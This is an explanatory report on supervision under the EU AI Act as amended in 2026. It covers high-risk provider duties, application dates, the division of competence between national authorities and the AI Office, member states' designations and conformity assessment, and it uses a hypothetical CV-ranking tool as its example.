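# How national and EU authorities supervise AI providers under the AI Act, and what they can check

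## What the AI Act asks of providers of high-risk systems, and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. It also requires transparency about chatbots and synthetic media, and has a separate chapter for the large models behind such products. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and changed some of the rules on supervision. It has been in force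 since 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes article by article.

Each member state's market surveillance authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the Act. The national authorities check AI systems on the market and can order corrections. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, since 2026, certain AI systems. Both face the hard question of how far an outsider can examine the choices made in building a system, such as its training data, its objective and the score at which it rejects someone. Answering it starts with what the Act requires of the company that built the system.

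### A product-safety law

The AI Act uses the procedures of EU product law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. A toy maker works out what the law requires, checks the toy against it, declares that the toy complies and puts it on sale, without the prior approval from a public authority that a new medicine needs. Authorities then inspect what is on the market.

Article 16 of the Act sets out the obligations of providers of high-risk systems. The provider must build the system to meet the technical requirements and run a quality management system. Before sale, it must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets those requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, registers the system in an EU database.

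A provider's duties continue after the sale. If it has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also keep the technical documentation for ten years and show that the system complies if an authority makes a reasoned request. An authority that opens a case will therefore usually begin with documentation written by the company under investigation, which makes the Act's rules on its contents especially important.

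### Who owes the duties, and for what

In a hypothetical case, a German company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion starts selling a CV-ranking tool to employers in several member states in January 2028. The tool, trained on employers' past hiring decisions, scores every applicant. Recruiters see only the applicants above a cut-off unless they open the full list.

The company is the *provider*. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The company is still the provider if it hires contractors to write the code or gives the tool away free. The employers are *deployers* because they use the system under their own authority in a professional activity, so a job-seeker who uses an AI tool at home to polish a CV is not a deployer.

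Under Article 25, a deployer, or anyone else, becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. On a plain reading, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants has changed its purpose in this way and takes on the provider's duties for the resulting system. The chatbot's original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

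A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat separately.

Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this route if one of those laws covers it as a product, or as a safety component of a product, and requires an outside body to assess the product. For example, software that looks for tumours in scans is high-risk where the medical devices regulation requires such an assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B of the annex, alongside cars and aircraft. The Act's provider duties do not apply directly to Section B products, so the requirements must be written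 into each sector's own law.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The German company's tool plainly falls under this point. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning, show it to an authority on request, and register the system. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling.

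The Commission's draft guidelines are consistent with this. Their examples of high-risk systems include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, writes that a tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, so long as the tool materially influences it. The introductory part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

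A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of tasks and has no single intended use, and developers can build it into many systems. The European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025), gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The provider of such a model has separate duties, which the Commission supervises. If the German company had built its CV tool on someone else's language model, the company would still be the tool's provider and owe every high-risk duty. It would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier, setting out the information and technical access it requires to comply.

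### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 set the technical requirements, and Article 17 adds a duty about how the provider runs its company. Each article affects some decision the provider makes while building the system.

| Article | What the provider must do | Design choice it touches, with the CV tool as example |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Which risk measures to build in: whether to hide low-scoring applicants at all |
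| 10, data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible; look for harmful bias and correct it | What the system learns from: employers' past hiring decisions |
| 11, technical documentation | Before sale, write a file with the contents listed in Annex IV, and keep it up to date | Which goal the system optimises, and the recorded reasons for choosing it |
| 12, logging | Build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | Which events leave a trace: scores, changes to the cut-off, recruiters' overrides |
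| 13, instructions | Tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it may fail | What recruiters learn about weak spots, such as unusual careers |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system, and to resist relying on it too much | How easily a recruiter can reach the full list, and what the screen shows |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and declare the accuracy level and metrics to deployers | Which errors to measure, and where to set the cut-off |
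| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design control, testing, data, incidents and staff responsibilities | Who in the company makes, reviews and signs off each of these choices |

The documentation duty may be the most useful of these to a supervisor, because it makes providers record reasoning that many would never write down unprompted. Annex IV requires the file to cover "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for, how much the different parameters matter, and which trade-offs the provider accepted in meeting the other requirements. The file must also describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them, and include test reports dated and signed by those responsible. The German company therefore has to state in writing that its tool predicts whom employers hired in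 the past, and explain why that is a reasonable stand-in for who would do the job well.

Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

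Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. If a recruiter rejects every applicant over fifty by hand, the employer is responsible. A provider could try to use this limit to blame its customers for failures that better design would have prevented, though the article does at least require it to assess foreseeable misuse.

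The Act sets no numerical threshold for how representative data must be, how accurate a hiring tool must be or how much residual risk is too much. The provider judges these first, and an authority that disagrees will have to base its case on terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable".

To test whether the CV tool marks down applicants of a certain ethnic origin, the German company may need data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law restricts. Article 4a, new in 2026, lets the company process such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must secure the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It can use this permission well before it is obliged to look for bias. According to the amendment's recitals (the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law), the EU made the permission available early so that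 providers could prepare.

Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures under thirteen headings, in proportion to their size. Small and medium-sized firms may also use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", which the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A company with €2 billion in turnover would almost certainly not qualify.

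### The dates, and why they moved

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2027. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The German company launches a month after the duties for its system start, so it must meet all of them from its first sale. As of December 2026, no authority has enforced these duties, because they do not apply yet.

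The recitals of the amendment give two main reasons for the delay. European standards bodies were late with the harmonised standards, the technical documents meant to turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into requirements an engineer can follow. Member states were late in setting up the authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. According to the European Union, starting in August 2026 would have raised providers' costs without good reason and put the working of the rules at risk.

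When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Euronews (2025) listed CV analysis among the uses it would affect. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), published by the law firm, explains that the duties would have started six months after a Commission decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for products. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead, which lets everyone plan but means the duties start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

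The supporting measures may well not all be ready comfortably before providers need them. The amendment's recitals call on the Commission to have them in place "in due time", but its record so far is mixed. The Act required guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Guidance on how to monitor a system after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use it before their obligations apply.

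The postponement covers only the rules on classification, the technical requirements and the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. The timetable for the rest of the Act did not change.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, measures to support staff's AI literacy, and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on outside assessment bodies, general-purpose models, governance and national penalties |
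| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including market surveillance and the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |
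| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Where a member state has set up a national authority, that authority can already act against prohibited practices. Several of these bans directly concern design, such as the ban on workplace systems that infer employees' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. The authority can also already enforce the transparency duties, on which the Commission published guidelines in July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

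An authority cannot yet object under Article 10 that a hiring tool's training data are unrepresentative. It also cannot demand the technical documentation described in Annex IV, because the provider's duties to write it and hand it over do not apply until December 2027. The article that classifies hiring tools as "high-risk" does not apply yet either.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. If a competitor of the German company releases its own CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it has none of the duties in the table of requirements unless it makes such a change. The prohibitions in Article 5 and data protection law apply regardless.

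Recital 39 of the amendment widens this exemption considerably. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the date, later units of the same "type and model" are exempt too. The competitor could sell one licence to one employer in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to hundreds of others in 2028 and after. The German company, which starts in January, would have to meet every requirement for a tool that might be identical. When the amendment was still a proposal, Cooley noted that this departs from the usual treatment of hardware, where new rules normally apply to every unit sold after they take effect, however old the model. A recital is not binding on its own, so a court could read Article 111(2) more narrowly. But this recital is the legislature's own explanation of what it meant, and providers will rely on it.

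How long the exemption lasts then depends on what counts as a significant change in design, a phrase the Act does not define. Orrick paraphrases the exemption as lasting until someone "substantially" modifies the system. This resembles "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. That definition fits badly because an exempt system never went through a conformity assessment. It is also unclear how to treat ordinary software maintenance. If a provider retrains its ranking model every quarter on fresh hiring data, it might say that the design has stayed the same, but an authority might answer that in machine learning the data are a large part of the design.

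The rule also gives providers an incentive to avoid thorough repairs. If a provider discovers in 2029 that its exempt tool unfairly gives women lower scores, it could patch the scores or rebuild the model. Rebuilding would probably be the better repair, but it is also more likely to trigger every duty from Article 9 onwards. Discrimination law still gives the provider and its customers a reason to fix the problem.

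The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case", even if the design has not changed. A pre-2027 tool built for recruitment in city administrations has until then, while one built for private firms could stay outside the Act indefinitely. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It is unclear whether the 2030 deadline applies to an old CV-ranking tool that its provider markets to "employers" in general, if some of them are town councils.

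## Which authority supervises which provider

The AI Act splits power over providers among many bodies. The competent body may be a telecoms regulator, a banking supervisor, a data protection authority or the AI Office in Brussels, depending on who built the system, what it does and whose model it runs on. Providers need to know which body supervises them well before December 2027, because the same bodies already enforce the prohibitions and the transparency duties.

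Most of the rules on national authorities are in the European Commission's *Article 74*, part of its online edition of the amended Act. Article 75 divides supervision between those authorities and the AI Office. The European Parliament and Council rewrote it in the 2026 amendment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, shows the old and new wording together in *Article 75* on its website.

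### Four questions, in order

For any given system, the first "yes" to one of these questions leads to the competent body.

1. Is an EU institution, body or agency providing or using the system? Its market surveillance authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor, who also oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Court of Justice is exempt when it acts as a court.
2. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? The AI Office is competent. The Commission designates such services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.
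3. Did one undertaking develop both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it? The AI Office is competent here too, with four exceptions.
4. Does the system belong to a regulated product, to a financial institution's services, or to law enforcement, migration, justice or elections? A specialised national authority is competent.

If the answer is "no" four times, the member state's general market surveillance authority is competent.

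The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises only the EU institutions. If the European Parliament's personnel department used the German company's CV tool, the Supervisor would check how Parliament used it. On a plain reading, national authorities would still supervise the company's sales to private employers.

For platforms, the AI Office's competence does not depend on who built the AI system. If a very large job-search platform licensed the German tool and built it into its site, the AI Office would supervise the German company for that system. The platform would stay under national supervision as a deployer, unless it put its own name on the tool and so became a provider. Article 75 leaves open whether the AI Office's competence would also cover copies the company sells directly to employers.

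The rule for AI systems built on the provider's own models changed most in 2026. The original Article 75 gave the AI Office supervisory powers when the same provider had developed both the model and the system, but it did not exclude national authorities. The AI Office's competence is now exclusive. For example, OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so only the AI Office enforces the Act's transparency duties against OpenAI for ChatGPT. The AI Office's competence also extends to whole undertakings, EU competition law's term for single economic units, such as a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. A group therefore can't avoid the AI Office by putting its model in one subsidiary and its product in another.

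The amendment leaves four kinds of own-model system with the national authorities:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply (point 2 of Annex III);
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
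- systems for the administration of justice (part of point 8 of Annex III).

According to the amendment's recitals, the exceptions exist mainly because some of these fields already have specialised supervisors. But they apply only to systems built on the provider's own model, not to those that are part of a very large online platform. If a bank's lending tool were part of a very large online marketplace, the AI Office would supervise it.

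The wording of the exception for police, border authorities and banks looks like a drafting mistake. Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions, so a police force's own system could never "fall under" it. The "fall under" condition is best read as applying only to the banks. Few police forces will ever train a general-purpose model, so a court may never need to decide the point.

The Commission also has sole authority over general-purpose models themselves, regardless of who builds products on them. A single product can therefore have a national authority supervising the system and the Commission supervising the model.

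### Five systems

The table applies the questions to four products. Its last column shows what happens if the provider builds the product on its own general-purpose model. For the CV tool, this creates a fifth case.

| System | Who supervises the provider | If built on the provider's own general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The German company's CV-ranking tool | General market surveillance authority | AI Office |
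| A credit scorer that a bank builds and uses | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| Medical software that looks for tumours in scans | Medical devices authority | Medical devices authority |
| Face recognition that a company sells to the police | Data protection authority, or another body with the same independence | AI Office, on a literal reading |

The German company trained its CV tool on past hiring decisions, so the tool does one job and involves no general-purpose model. Article 74 also provides no specialised supervisor for recruitment, so the general authority supervises the company.

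If the company rebuilds the tool on a large language model that it trained itself, the AI Office takes over supervision of the tool, since none of the four exceptions covers employment. National authorities still supervise the employers as deployers. If a rejected applicant complains, the AI Office could examine how the tool scores people, and a national authority could examine how the recruiter used the scores.

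If the company licenses another firm's language model instead, the national authority still supervises the tool. The case is harder when a company retrains someone else's model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one, which would move supervision of the tool to the EU authority. Providers can therefore influence who supervises them through a technical decision that applicants and employers may never hear about.

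Each national authority is responsible for its own country's territory, so the German company, which sells in several member states, may have to deal with an authority in each. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, contrasts this with EU data protection law, under which authorities must work through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases. The AI Act has no equivalent for national authorities. They can propose joint investigations with each other or the Commission into high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states, and the AI Office helps coordinate these.

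Under Article 74(6), the authority that supervises a bank's financial services also supervises its high-risk AI if the AI is directly connected with those services. This includes a credit scorer but not a tool that the bank uses to hire its own staff, which the general authority would supervise. A member state can choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. National authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's common supervision system should also give the European Central Bank any information relevant to its work.

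If the bank instead buys its scorer from a technology company that built it on the company's own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company and the financial supervisor would still supervise the bank. This is because the exception in Article 75 covers only systems that financial institutions *provide*.

For medical software, the authority that already supervises medical devices also applies the AI Act, unless the member state names another authority and ensures that the two coordinate. If device law has its own equivalent procedures for dealing with risky products, the authority uses those instead of the AI Act's. For cars, aircraft and machinery, supervision depends on each sector's own law.

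Member states must choose either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions, including independence, to supervise biometric systems used in law enforcement, border management, justice or elections. The same rule applies to the other high-risk uses in law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A shop that uses face recognition to spot known thieves is not a law enforcement authority, so on most readings the general authority would supervise its system. Supervision may not interfere with judges' independence.

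The last entry in the table is surprising. The exception for law enforcement covers systems that the police provide, but police forces will often buy their software from a company. If that company built its product on its own general-purpose model, Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over the company. National authorities still supervise the police as a deployer, and the relevant national authority must assist the AI Office whenever an investigation involves a public authority's data or system. This division fits poorly with the recital's aim of leaving specialised fields to national supervisors. A court could read the exception more broadly, but the wording is fairly clear.

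### When national authorities need the AI Office

A national authority that suspects an infringement by a provider under the AI Office's exclusive competence can't open its own case. It can ask the AI Office to act, giving the provider's name, the facts and the relevant provisions. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and report within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. It can decline even if the national authority has a strong case.

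The request has to go through the member state's single point of contact, the authority that represents the country in dealings under the Act, so a state that has not named one can't use this route. Article 75a(2) also lets market surveillance authorities send requests to the AI Office and does not mention the contact point, but a state without a market surveillance authority can't use that route either.

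National authorities supervise general-purpose *systems*, such as a chatbot that one company builds on another's model, but sometimes involve the AI Office. If deployers can use such a system directly for a high-risk purpose and a national authority has sufficient reason to think it breaks the rules, the authority must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information.

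### Supporting bodies and their limits

Several other bodies appear in the Act's governance chapters. None of them can order a provider to change a system.

*Notifying authorities* approve and monitor the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. As Marcelin points out, they don't carry out these assessments themselves. A notifying authority can withdraw an organisation's approval, but it has no power over the provider whose system that organisation passed. According to Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the European Data Protection Supervisor is both the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority for EU institutions.

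*Fundamental-rights bodies* are national public authorities that enforce EU law on matters such as discrimination and data protection. An equality body that investigates the CV tool can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. It can't declare the tool in breach of the AI Act or fine the company under it, but it keeps its powers under other law, including any power to demand information directly from the company. Fundamental-rights bodies are the only group of authorities that every member state has, at least on paper. The country entries in the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 tracker add up to 213 such bodies, from one in Hungary to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

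The European AI Board has one delegate from each country, while the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor only observe. The Board can only advise and coordinate, as Marcelin notes, so it can't overrule a national authority. If the German and Spanish authorities disagree about what "sufficiently representative" data means for a hiring tool, the Board can discuss the question and recommend a common view. Its data protection counterpart, the European Data Protection Board, can settle some disputes between authorities with a binding decision.

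*The scientific panel* consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects. It advises the AI Office, and national authorities can ask for its help too, though their governments may have to pay the experts' fees. The panel can tell an authority that a provider's bias test was weak, but the authority has to decide whether the provider broke the law by relying on it.

*The advisory forum* advises the Board and the Commission. Its members come from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. It has no enforcement role in individual cases, which probably avoids conflicts of interest, since its members may include competitors of the company under investigation.

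### How many member states have named their authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and to choose a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. Most member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025.

In March 2026, Marcelin found contact points for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's public list. The list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still had eight in April, but three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were marked as awaiting a final national decision.

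In the newest full count, dated 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that nine member states had designated both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had neither.

The two lists don't match well. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta count as complete in the tracker but had no entry on the Commission's list in April. Latvia had an entry, but the tracker treats its arrangements only as a ministry report's recommendation. The Commission lists contact points, whereas the Institute looks for legal designations of both authorities, which better show whether anyone can act.

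Germany has since passed its law, which brings the total to at least ten, assuming the other nine have not changed. Poland may have done so too, since the lower house of its parliament adopted a bill on 11 June. In Austria, the opposition Grüne (2026) complained in a press release on 30 July that the government had still not named an authority and that there was no sign of a bill. The party has a motive to criticise the government, but the tracker had reported the same gap six weeks earlier.

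Denmark's place among the complete states is a little uncertain. On 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor. But a Danish law in force since August 2025 gives the job to the Agency for Digital Government, alongside the data protection authority and the court administration. Both accounts could be right if that law does not cover the duties that began in August 2026.

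Two much higher figures are also in circulation. The Institute's tracker shows that all 27 member states have now listed their fundamental-rights bodies, but 27 is cited elsewhere as the number of states that have designated their authorities. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that member states also complied with the duty to notify their market surveillance authorities.

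CMS's figure of 2,000 authorities appears to come from the Commission's lists of authorities that check ordinary products, which cover 38 categories, including cosmetics, tyre labels, tobacco and crystal glass. CMS's examples include a Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. Some of these authorities will apply the AI Act, because Article 74 makes the existing product authority responsible for AI in regulated products. But the Act's high-risk duties apply directly only to products under the 11 laws in Section A of Annex I. Most of the 38 categories are unrelated to those laws, and being on the list does not make an authority competent to supervise a CV-ranking tool. Many bodies will interpret the same vague terms, as CMS says, but far fewer than 2,000 will have a real role.

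### Whether the Commission has taken states to task

The Commission warns on its page on market surveillance authorities that it "may" open infringement proceedings against a state that misses the designation deadline. It does not appear to have done so under the AI Act, but only a full search of its public register of infringement decisions could confirm this.

EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Commission sent letters of formal notice to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate authorities properly under another law, the EU's Deforestation Regulation. These letters are the first step in infringement proceedings. The states have two months to reply, after which the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion. Bulgaria and Greece were also among the six states without any AI Act authority in June.

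The deadline under the Deforestation Regulation was 30 December 2023, so the first letters in these cases took almost three years. At the same pace, letters about the AI Act would go out in mid-2028, half a year after the duties for hiring tools begin. One example is weak evidence for a forecast. The EU had postponed the main duties of the Deforestation Regulation, which may have made the missing authorities seem less urgent, but it has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties as well.

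### Germany, Spain, Italy and Ireland

Member states have a lot of freedom in how they organise supervision. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Finland spread the work over existing agencies, including those for energy, transport and medicines. The four countries in the table fall somewhere between these two models.

| Country | Market surveillance | Single point of contact | Notifying authority | Legal status |
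|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur in the central role, with others for some sectors | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur, under the government's draft | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | AI supervisory agency (AESIA), with sector authorities | AESIA | Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, proposed | Agency founded in 2023; law still a draft in June 2026 |
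| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency, with financial supervisors | National Cybersecurity Agency | Agency for Digital Italy | Law in force since 10 October 2025 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Enterprise minister, until a new national AI Office takes over | Two ministers and two regulators | Statutory instrument of 2025 |

Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates the country's electricity, gas, telecoms, postal and rail networks. The press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) announced that the agency was taking on the central role in implementing the AI Act with immediate effect. The agency is also Germany's sole contact for the Commission and the other member states' contact points, according to its *Single Point of Contact*. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, welcomed the decision to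 concentrate supervision in one agency but called for capable authorities to be built up quickly. Its members have a commercial interest in the outcome because their business is product testing.

*KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, by the German privacy consultancy Dr. Datenschutz, argues that for companies using AI, the data protection authorities are usually more important than the new AI authority, the Bundesnetzagentur. This seems plausible for now, at least for employers. Data protection authorities can already examine how hiring tools process personal data, while the Bundesnetzagentur has no high-risk duties to enforce until December 2027. The argument is less convincing for companies that build these tools, because the high-risk duties apply to their design choices.

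Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, early but was late to finish the legislation around it. According to CMS, the draft law would put AESIA in charge of most of the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the high-risk uses in points 1 to 5 of Annex III, which include recruitment. Italy, the first member state to pass a national implementing law, put a cybersecurity agency in charge, although its law also names the central bank and the securities and insurance supervisors. Ireland's 15 bodies already know their own sectors, but providers and applicants with a complaint have to find the right one. The planned national AI Office, which the government expected to set up by August 2026, is supposed to coordinate these bodies.

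If the German company sells its CV tool in all four countries, it will answer to a network regulator, a dedicated AI agency, a cybersecurity agency and one of Ireland's sector bodies. All four will apply the same articles but may well start from different concerns. A cybersecurity agency knows how to test whether someone can manipulate a system, but it may have less experience assessing whether past hiring decisions are a fair basis for judging applicants.

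Some countries have given these roles to a government minister, which raises a separate problem. Ireland's enterprise minister is the contact point and a notifying authority, and Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. Article 70 requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not explicitly require them to be separate from the government. A minister whose job is to promote business could find it awkward to act against a successful domestic AI company. Article 74(8) sets stricter conditions on independence for law enforcement, migration and justice, but these do not cover hiring tools.

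## Who checks a system before it is sold

Most of the high-risk systems in Annex III will go on sale without anyone outside the company examining their design. In seven of the annex's eight areas, including recruitment, education and credit, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration and can then sell it. Only some biometric systems and some regulated products need an outside examiner. No provider has had to follow these procedures yet, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

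### The provider classifies its own system

A company with software for one of the uses in Annex III first decides whether that software is high-risk at all. To use the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, the software must meet at least one of four conditions. In recruitment, these might cover software that does the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs in different formats into one template;
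- improves something a person has already finished, such as a recruiter's interview notes;
- detects patterns in past decisions, such as a recruiter growing stricter over the year, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating applicants' certificates.

The German company's CV tool is excluded because it profiles applicants, but other products are harder to classify. Software that reads each applicant's years of experience from a CV and sorts the CVs by that number could count as preparatory work or as a crude form of profiling. The provider decides which it is, and no authority has to agree before the product goes on sale.

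The provider must document its assessment and register the system in the EU database. In 2026, however, the European Parliament and Council removed from the database entry the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still names the provider and the product and gives the product's purpose, its status and the condition the provider relies on. The Spanish authority can therefore see that a company claims to sell a "preparatory" tool, but not why the company thinks the tool is preparatory or whether it sells the tool in Spain. The authority has to ask for the full assessment to find out.

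According to the amendment's recitals, the shorter entry is more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. But this assumes that the provider classified its system correctly, which is what an authority would want to check. The saving also looks small, since the provider has to write the full assessment anyway. An authority can have a wrong classification corrected under Article 80, but it first needs a reason to single out that entry.

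### Internal control and notified bodies

Once a provider accepts that its system is high-risk, it usually checks the system itself, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines its technical documentation against the Act's technical requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Annex VI does not require the reviewer to be independent of the design team or to write a report.

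The alternative, in Annex VII, involves a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The table compares the two procedures, using the amended text as Osborne Clarke reproduces it.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Provider checks its own | Body approves it, then audits it periodically |
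| Technical documentation | Provider examines its own file | Body examines the file and can demand more evidence |
| Tests | Provider's own | Body can require further tests and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
| Training, validation and test data | No outside access | Full access where relevant and necessary, including remotely |
| Trained model and its parameters | No outside access | Access on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
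| Premises | No outside access | Body can enter the places where the provider designs, develops and tests |
| Later changes | Provider decides whether it needs a new assessment | Body decides |
| Result | Provider's declaration | Certificate, plus the provider's declaration |

A notified body can thus examine a provider's data fairly early, but the model itself only as a last resort. For a face recognition system, it could count the dark-skinned faces in the training set and test whether the system makes more mistakes on them, without examining the model's internals. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why. The provider must then retrain the system before applying again. No one has a comparable power over a hiring tool's training data before the tool is sold.

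The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. The Act makes it harder for a provider to try several bodies until one approves its system. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and each body must tell the others which certificates it has refused or withdrawn. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, but the body can renew them after a new assessment.

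Both procedures assess a system at one moment, but providers keep changing their software. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its documentation. Such a system can therefore keep learning for years after a single assessment if its changes were planned and documented this way.

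*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) identifies a related gap. The Act has a test for when an updated system becomes a different system, but for stand-alone systems it has no test of its own for when two versions on sale at the same time count as one. One of the paper's examples is two airport face recognition systems that use the same underlying models but differ in speed and interface. The German company would face this problem if it tuned a separate version of its tool on each large customer's hiring records. Under internal control, it would decide for itself whether one assessment covered every version.

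### When a third party must examine the system

Point 1 of Annex III covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their biometric data or infer their emotions. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's own "common specifications". Under Article 43(1), a provider must use a notified body in any of these situations:

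- there are no harmonised standards and no common specifications;
- the provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
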